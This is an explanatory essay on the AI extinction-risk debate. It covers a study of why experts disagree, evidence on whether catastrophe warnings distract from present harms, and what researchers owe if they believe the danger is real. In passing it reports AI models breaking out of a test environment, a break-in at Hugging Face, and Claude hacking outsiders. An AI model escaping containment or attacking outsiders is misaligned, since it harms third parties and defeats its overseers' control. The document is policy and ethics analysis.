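If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different values, more evidence won't help much. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether values are the main source of disagreement, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several AI models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. The models also filled in unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

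The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The models then looked for the disagreements at the root, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
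|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that advanced AI will arrive gradually and that good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that a system able to rewrite itself can never be made permanently safe, and that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures.

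This is encouraging, because experiments and incidents can change people's minds about causes and forecasts. It also fits the debate over Thorstad's paper, which is about how trained systems will behave. But guests on a technology podcast are not typical of everyone in the dispute, and the study compared their views on how dangerous AI is, a question that would probably lead them to argue about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that the risk was 1% and still disagree about whether a company may take it.

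## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

The distraction argument holds that talk of a future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Evidence could settle much of the dispute over it. El Louadi makes a strong version of the charge, calling the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance by technology companies and their control of computing power. If the critics are right, even a sincere warning harms people. For example, a tenant unfairly rejected by a landlord's software is worse off if the regulators who might have helped are busy with superintelligence.

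### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It helps technology executives to dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
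   - It leads politicians to focus their bills on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with that harm.

All four parts of the first premise are empirical claims about cause and effect. The second is largely empirical too, because it depends on whether time and money spent on one danger would otherwise have gone to the other. None of the premises is moral, so the conclusion is only that a distraction occurs, not that it is wrong.

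Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would detract from addressing present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in theirs, even though they played down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted on a present harm by signing several bills on deepfakes, but he vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

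Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence about how companies frame the debate. They cite Google's decision in 2024 to take an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. This shows that a company will react to an embarrassing failure, but not what its lobbyists discuss in private. The group concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so critics may want stronger evidence than the group's failure to find signs of distraction.

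Richards and colleagues offer a simpler mechanism, in which people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is surely true, but it doesn't show where the attention paid to extinction comes from. Someone who reads an article about rogue AI might otherwise have read about biased hiring software, or about football. The article might also make them more interested in AI generally, and so more likely to read about hiring software later.

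Warnings could divert public concern, press coverage, or money and legislation, and an effect on one of these need not extend to the others.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings affect public concern. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

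In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The main measures were whether AI can cause the outcome, how likely it is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below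 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
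| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the first study, the warnings also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

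The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk gave present harms a lower impact rating. We would expect this if the distraction argument were right, and the result only just missed statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and did not reproduce it, so chance is the most likely explanation. But Study 3 included no Britons, so nobody has repeated the British half of the experiment. The impact question is also hard to interpret, because participants rated existential risks about the same as present harms, which is odd if they thought it asked how bad each outcome would be.

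The experiments measured individuals' reactions to a single set of headlines. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, or whether a minister who hears about extinction every week stops reading reports on discrimination. People can also rate two problems as equally serious and still spend all their time on one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals that doesn't settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

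Longer exposure can change minds much more. At the Harvard event on extinction, which lasted about an hour, the median attendee's estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. But the organisers did not ask about present harms, so it is unknown whether attendees left caring less about them.

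### What worries people most

Warnings of extinction may have drawn too little public attention to take much away from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. News of this present harm seems to have drawn people's attention to regulation, which years of warnings about catastrophe had not done.

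Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. People therefore had to choose between messages, whereas if they had rated them one at a time, they could have called them all important.

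Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

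Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health average was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. A better-written message about extinction might also have scored higher. The test also measured what persuades people to act, not what they consider most serious.

The people who ran this test want stronger rules against AI risks, including extinction. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because public pressure on those subjects could lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If campaigners took this advice, their fear of catastrophe would lead them to talk more about present harms. They would also be open to a different complaint, that they were hiding their main reason for wanting the rules.

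The differences are smaller when pollsters ask about each worry separately. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In several polls, about 60% worried about losing control of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% of Americans worried about people using AI to cause political chaos, and 71% about AI putting too many people permanently out of work. Many people therefore seem to worry about both kinds of danger, and to put familiar ones first mainly when they have to choose.

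Experts do not divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three types of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, the centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. Each of these three risks has both a present form and a catastrophic one.

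### Press coverage

Newspapers matter to this dispute because they often expose harms that officials have missed or hidden. For example, investigative journalists helped uncover the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. If editors had sent those journalists to write about superintelligence instead, the wronged parents might have waited longer for justice.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied online news published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used an AI model to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI, and sorted the effects into seven categories. An article could fall into several of them.

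Extinction did not dominate the American articles. Of these, 37% covered social, economic and environmental harm, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered discrimination and toxic content. Another 20% fell into a category for AI safety, failures and limitations. That category includes extinction but also ordinary defects, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily, so the share of articles about extinction must have been lower.

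In their coverage of AI safety, right-wing American outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable systems. Yet right-wing outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more than any others did, in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% on the left. Much of this coverage was about bias against conservatives, such as an image generator that portrayed America's founders as people of colour. People who put present harms first are mostly concerned about other victims, so a high share of articles on discrimination does not mean the press was covering the harms that worry them.

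The study is good evidence against the claim that the press wrote about little except doomsday. But it combines nearly three years of articles, so it can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose. It also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

### Legislation and official priorities

Distraction would do the most damage in government, and critics have some real examples of it. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers document and those that governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks of large AI models and found a substantial number on bias and discrimination. They contrast this with the Bletchley Park summit and the G7's talks on AI, which they say prioritized speculative catastrophes.

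The complaint about the summit is partly fair. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected to catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. The British organisers similarly said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, a defence that works only if they do deal with it.

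American state governments do appear to be discussing it. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, and compared the risks in them with those in a large collection of research papers:

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
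| AI performing worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| People losing agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

No committee mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although nearly all the reports date from after the warnings of spring 2023. This is strong evidence that talk of an AI takeover did not draw these committees' attention from discrimination. The committees only advise legislatures, but their reports show what state officials were concerned about.

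The reports also suggest that hope of economic growth may have done more than fear of extinction to draw attention from present harms. The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks, from zero to two. On the use of AI in government services, the 18 reports earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and only 21 for risks. On farming, they described benefits but no risks. Eleven of the committees said they wanted economic growth from AI. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups.

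*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that 597 of 684 federal governance documents, or 87%, did not cover unfair discrimination at all, and only 37 covered it well. This is serious neglect, but it isn't evidence that warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from discrimination unless the same documents covered catastrophe more, or earlier documents covered discrimination more.

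Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories of catastrophe already influence policy. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed. The veto only partly weakens their argument, because even a failed bill uses up legislators' time. They are less convincing when they say that investors close to the Trump administration have moved existential risk to the centre of American policy. The administration has mostly dismantled federal rules on AI, including President Biden's executive order of 2023, which had covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

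Their best example is a European one, the code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that worked on it. As Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* explains, the third draft required companies to assess only four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control
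- harmful manipulation

The drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners objected that measures against child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent had also become voluntary.

The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI kept risks associated with catastrophe on a list and removed present harms, as one would expect if warnings of catastrophe draw attention from those harms. However, the drafters' reason seems to have been legal. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), they read the EU's AI Act as covering only risks that arise from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. Less advanced software can be biased too, so on this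 reading bias falls outside the code. The Center calls the reading too narrow and points out that the Act itself gives harmful bias as an example of the risks it means. Concern about catastrophe may have made the narrow reading more attractive, but nobody has shown that it did.

Britain provides a similar case. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would study everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", The Independent reports. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on the most serious risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was "deeply concerned"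 by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was addressing bias through other programmes, including a competition for technical solutions to discrimination. If so, the work was moved rather than abandoned, though a competition is a modest substitute for a national institute. The reorganisation that dropped bias from the renamed institute's work also increased attention to other present harms, by adding a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The stated reason for the change was national security, and Kyle mentioned the possible danger from AI models themselves only at the end of his letter.

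### Money

If warnings of catastrophe drew attention from present harms, the clearest sign would be a fall in funding for organisations that work on those harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review of grants and search trends that found no such fall. The Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Its support for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 to $440,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

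These figures rule out an immediate collapse in grants. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so the awards of August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the extinction statement, and the figures end that year. The search data are also reassuring but limited. Interest in algorithmic bias rose after the warnings of spring 2023, but so did interest in AI as a whole. A statistical model designed to separate the two showed mostly small effects in both directions. More searches about existential risk were associated with fewer about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League.

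Critics can point out that Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety far exceeds what these organisations receive. The gap shows that AI safety has richer supporters, but it would show diversion only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms from AI. A funder that also pays for work on malaria and pandemics might well have spent it on those. Talent may be more likely than money to be diverted, since a young researcher who studies how to control superintelligence could often have studied bias with the same skills. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off inside companies, where removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

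### Whether a distraction would be wrong

Even if warnings of catastrophe were proven to draw attention from present harms, it would not follow that people should stop giving them. That depends on whether the danger is real and how large it is. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, and better data on attention can't settle that.

Diverting attention from present harms can be wrong however great the danger of catastrophe is. A company that talks about extinction to escape a rule on hiring software wrongs the applicants the software rejects, even if everything it says about extinction is true.

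Because attention is limited, present harms could also distract governments from catastrophe. Half of the state committees discussed AI that performs worse for some groups, and none discussed AI that pursues its own goals. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely could make this complaint with as much evidence as the critics have for theirs.

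## What researchers and companies owe if they believe the danger is real

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on training new models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly replied that he agreed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger stayed in his job. The two men largely agree about the danger and differ mainly over what someone who believes in it should do.

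Coxon gave his reasons in a thread that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces. He thinks many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake. He says people at Anthropic have, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thinks no private company should start such a gamble by itself, and that only extraordinary confidence that no better course exists could justify it. He believes a better course is for companies and countries to agree to slow down, perhaps with a temporary ban on making models more capable.

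He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*.

Hubinger explained himself much less. He wrote that Anthropic is trying its best, but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. This explains why he doesn't condemn his employer, but not why he thinks it should continue. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* infers that he accepts the reasoning about competitors that Coxon rejected. He may, but he did not say so in his reply.

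His candour makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. A driver who fails to notice that his brakes are worn is negligent, but one who knows and sets off anyway is reckless, which is worse unless he has a very good reason. Anthropic needs such a reason, because it can't plead ignorance when its own head of alignment research puts the chance of extinction at one in ten. The writer Cal Newport goes further and calls the statement a threat in the title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, although people make threats to get something and Hubinger demanded nothing.

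### The race argument

The race argument is the reason companies most need to defend. It holds that a careful developer should keep building because a less careful one would otherwise develop powerful AI first. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

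An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose a careless company leads the field and would build a superintelligence with a 12% chance of killing everyone. A careful company could overtake it and build one with a 9% chance. If nothing else changed, the careful company would save 0.03 × 8 billion = 240 million lives in expectation by entering the race.

But a new competitor also gives everyone a reason to hurry. If the haste adds four percentage points to the 9% risk, the total is 13%, and the careful company has made things worse. If it adds only one point, the total is 10%, and the company's entry helps.

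This assumes that the careful company is certain to win. If it wins with probability p, and its entry adds a points to the risk whoever wins, the total risk in percent is

9p + 12(1 − p) + a

This is below 12 only if a is less than 3p. A company with an even chance of winning therefore helps only if it adds less than 1.5 points of risk, and one with a 25% chance only if it adds less than 0.75. Nobody can measure a difference that small. AI researchers' estimates of the total risk range from almost zero to almost certain, so a company that claims to know it is three points safer than its rival, and that its haste adds only one point, is mostly expressing confidence in itself. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps justify pushing ahead.

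The argument gets worse when every company uses it. Suppose three more companies join the careless leader. Each adds one percentage point of risk through haste, but believes it will more than offset this because its own model will be three points safer than anyone else's. If none is actually safer than the leader, the risk rises from 12% to 15%, although every founder meant to lower it. Something like this reasoning helped to create Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI. One of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they had felt that safety was not the priority there, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. They may have been right, but by leaving they also gave OpenAI one of its strongest competitors.

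The race argument also depends on what the rival would do if the careful company stopped. In the version where haste adds one point, and the careful company is sure to win, the risks are:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company stops | Near zero | 12% |
| Careful company builds | 9% | 10% |

Building lowers the risk if the careful company's rival also builds, but raises it from almost nothing to 9% if the rival would stop. So a company that cared only about safety would build only while it believed its rival would not stop, and it would want an agreement to stop much more than it wanted to win.

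People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The comparison fits companies that also want the profits or power of coming first. A company that says it races only for safety can stop more easily, because it needs only enough trust or inspection to believe that the others have stopped too. It therefore owes the public a serious effort to reach an agreement that all of them stop.

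### Joining a company that might cause extinction

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), published ten months before Coxon resigned, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the opposite choice at length. Carlsmith, whose argument about power-seeking AI is one of the standard ones, was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave.

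Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might cause this or play an important part in it. He concedes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also denies that medical and economic benefits can currently justify building superintelligence, since even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway.

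He nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most advanced models, publish demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and lobby for regulation, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else, and some might be more useful in governments or nonprofits.

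He also does not think his decision depends on whether the company does more good than harm. People who join a harmful organisation usually make it better at doing harm, but he believes some jobs inside one can reduce that harm. He might be right about his own job, because if Claude's instructions contain a dangerous mistake, someone has to find it, and a philosopher who has spent years on the problem is a sensible person to ask. Coxon could not easily have made the same argument, because his job was to make models more capable.

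One commenter on the post wrote that it reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to defend a decision he knew was wrong. Another answered that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. Outsiders can't know his motives, but rationalisation doesn't require bad faith. A salary, interesting work and admired colleagues can easily sway someone's conclusion without their noticing when it depends on quantities that nobody can measure.

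Carlsmith took some precautions against this. He plans to manage his finances so that he can leave comfortably, and he negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. If he can't do the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also says Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race by itself, but he doesn't say what should trigger this, and another commenter asked him about it. Anyone who takes such a job would be better protected against rationalisation if they wrote down beforehand what would make them quit.

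He also accepts that his presence could lend the company legitimacy. Customers, recruits and legislators may reasonably think that a company can't be very reckless if people like him are willing to work there. Publishing his disagreements helps those who read them, but far more people will hear that Anthropic employs worried philosophers than will read about their worries. But insiders can also make a warning more credible. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) argues in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's thread spread so widely because people still inside the companies confirmed it. Hubinger could give that confirmation only because he had stayed.

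### A duty not to take part

Some critics object to these calculations because they think helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a person needs a very good reason to keep building such a thing, and that the obvious first step is to stop and tell others to stop.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and develop the weapons sooner. Someone who looks only at consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions and treated them as just a means of improving the outcome.

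Refusing is less obviously right if the weapons threaten George's own family and he could work on the safety catch. An army doctor in an unjust war faces a similar problem. The doctor doesn't fight, and treats patients who would otherwise suffer, but also helps keep the war going by keeping soldiers healthy. Safety researchers similarly make AI less dangerous but also easier to sell. Carlsmith does not try to resolve the question of principle, but he reports a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, are acting rightly. That will not persuade anyone with the opposite intuition, and someone who thinks it wrong to take part is unlikely to change their mind because the people taking part are thoughtful.

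Scott Alexander, another well-known blogger, opposes telling worried employees and companies to stop even if nobody else does. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander supports working for a global pause but expects it to fail, and thinks that if the most worried people have quit by then, the least worried will build superintelligence. Mowshowitz replies that resigning loudly clearly works. Coxon's resignation gives him some support, since within a week of it Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down. But the July break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry, so it is hard to know how much the resignation added.

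A duty not to take part could also vary with the job, applying most clearly to people who make models more capable, especially if they could easily find other work, and least clearly to outside inspectors. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, to join METR, the independent group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, warned that "most people could die" while announcing that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

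### The physicists and the atmosphere

Häggström's precedent is the first nuclear test. The fear behind it began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in a 1959 interview that they had agreed to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below about three in a million. Bethe rejected any talk of odds because he considered the disaster impossible.

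If Compton remembered correctly, Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times the risk that the bomb's builders would accept. So the precedent supports checking for a catastrophe before proceeding, but it doesn't support going ahead when the people who checked still think a catastrophe is fairly likely.

The physicists could calculate their risk because they knew roughly how nitrogen nuclei react and how hot gas loses energy, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. But calculations can be wrong, as Ord points out in *The Precipice*. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

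A small group of scientists, officers and officials made the decision in 1945, and the public could not object because it did not know the weapon existed. AI companies are more open, since anyone can read their employees' warnings. But the physicists worked for an elected government during a world war, while the companies decide for themselves and are preparing to sell shares.

The bomb project also shows that people who join a race to beat a rival may keep going after the rival drops out. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left late in 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb more than two months after Germany surrendered. By then they had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and curiosity. An AI company that builds only because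 of its rivals should therefore expect to find new reasons to continue if those rivals drop out.

### Warning people and publishing the evidence

The least controversial duty is to warn people. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, while Nolan counts more than 1,300.

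People who sign a joint letter are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than someone who resigns, and harder to punish because there are so many of them. These signatories also asked for a way to slow everybody at once, which a sincere believer in the race argument needs. But they put the burden on the government and, like the executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement, could go straight back to work. This is more defensible for a junior engineer than for a co-founder, who can influence how fast the company moves.

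Warnings also have to be candid. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear only in private. Nolan quotes Marks: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Coxon and Marks are right, the best-informed people have been telling the public a milder version of what they believe. That would be a serious failing in people who ask for the public's trust, even though critics suspect that louder warnings also serve the companies' interests.

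Companies that sell shares to the public already have a legal duty of this kind, to tell investors about the main risks to the business. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI may have to disclose existential risks when they go public. It would be odd if shareholders were entitled to a franker account of the danger than everyone else whose life is at stake.

People who warn should also separate what they know from what they guess. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic about present AI, makes this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but not as an authority on whether humanity will survive. The size of Coxon's audience doesn't help settle whether it will. More than 100 million people viewed his post within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's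 similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg points out that once a belief spreads because others already hold it, it can spread equally well whether it is true or false.

Outsiders can judge a warning better if they can see the evidence, and often only the company that observed dangerous behaviour in its own models can publish that evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for disclosing break-ins by their models, since the disclosures embarrassed them shortly before they planned to sell shares.

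But companies also choose how to explain what they disclose. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, according to its critic Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company has an interest in blaming a badly configured test, so outside investigators should see the raw records as well as the company's conclusions.

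Even honest publication doesn't fulfill the duty if nobody acts on what is published. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI released with each major model, then resigned and said publicly that the companies aren't nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson worries mostly about ordinary dangers, not extinction. So someone can conclude that a company is failing in its duties without believing there is a 10% risk of extinction.

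### Refusing to help and reporting wrongdoing

Coxon's resignation is the clearest recent example of refusing. He told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he isn't free of financial interests, but he gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning.

Employees can also refuse particular tasks without resigning. Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. A researcher could say no to that and keep working on everything else. They would give up less than by resigning and might achieve more, because a company can easily replace one engineer but would struggle to replace everyone qualified to run its largest training jobs. Such a refusal works best if colleagues agree on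 it in advance, so that nobody has to decide alone.

Reporting wrongdoing is a separate duty, and for years employment contracts made it harder. El Observador reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could keep criticising the company. His colleague William Saunders left the same year and later testified before the US Senate. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith thinks they were bad and says the company has since stopped using and enforcing them. A company that believes it is handling a danger to everyone has no good reason to buy the silence of the people who know most about it, and it can protect its trade secrets with a much narrower contract.

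In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked the companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and to stop retaliating against those who spoke out. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the employees was legal.

California has partly closed this gap. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected certain employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff a way to report such concerns anonymously. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only reports made to the authorities or inside the company. Hubinger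 would probably qualify, but Coxon probably would not, since he trained models, described no particular violation and posted his complaint on X.

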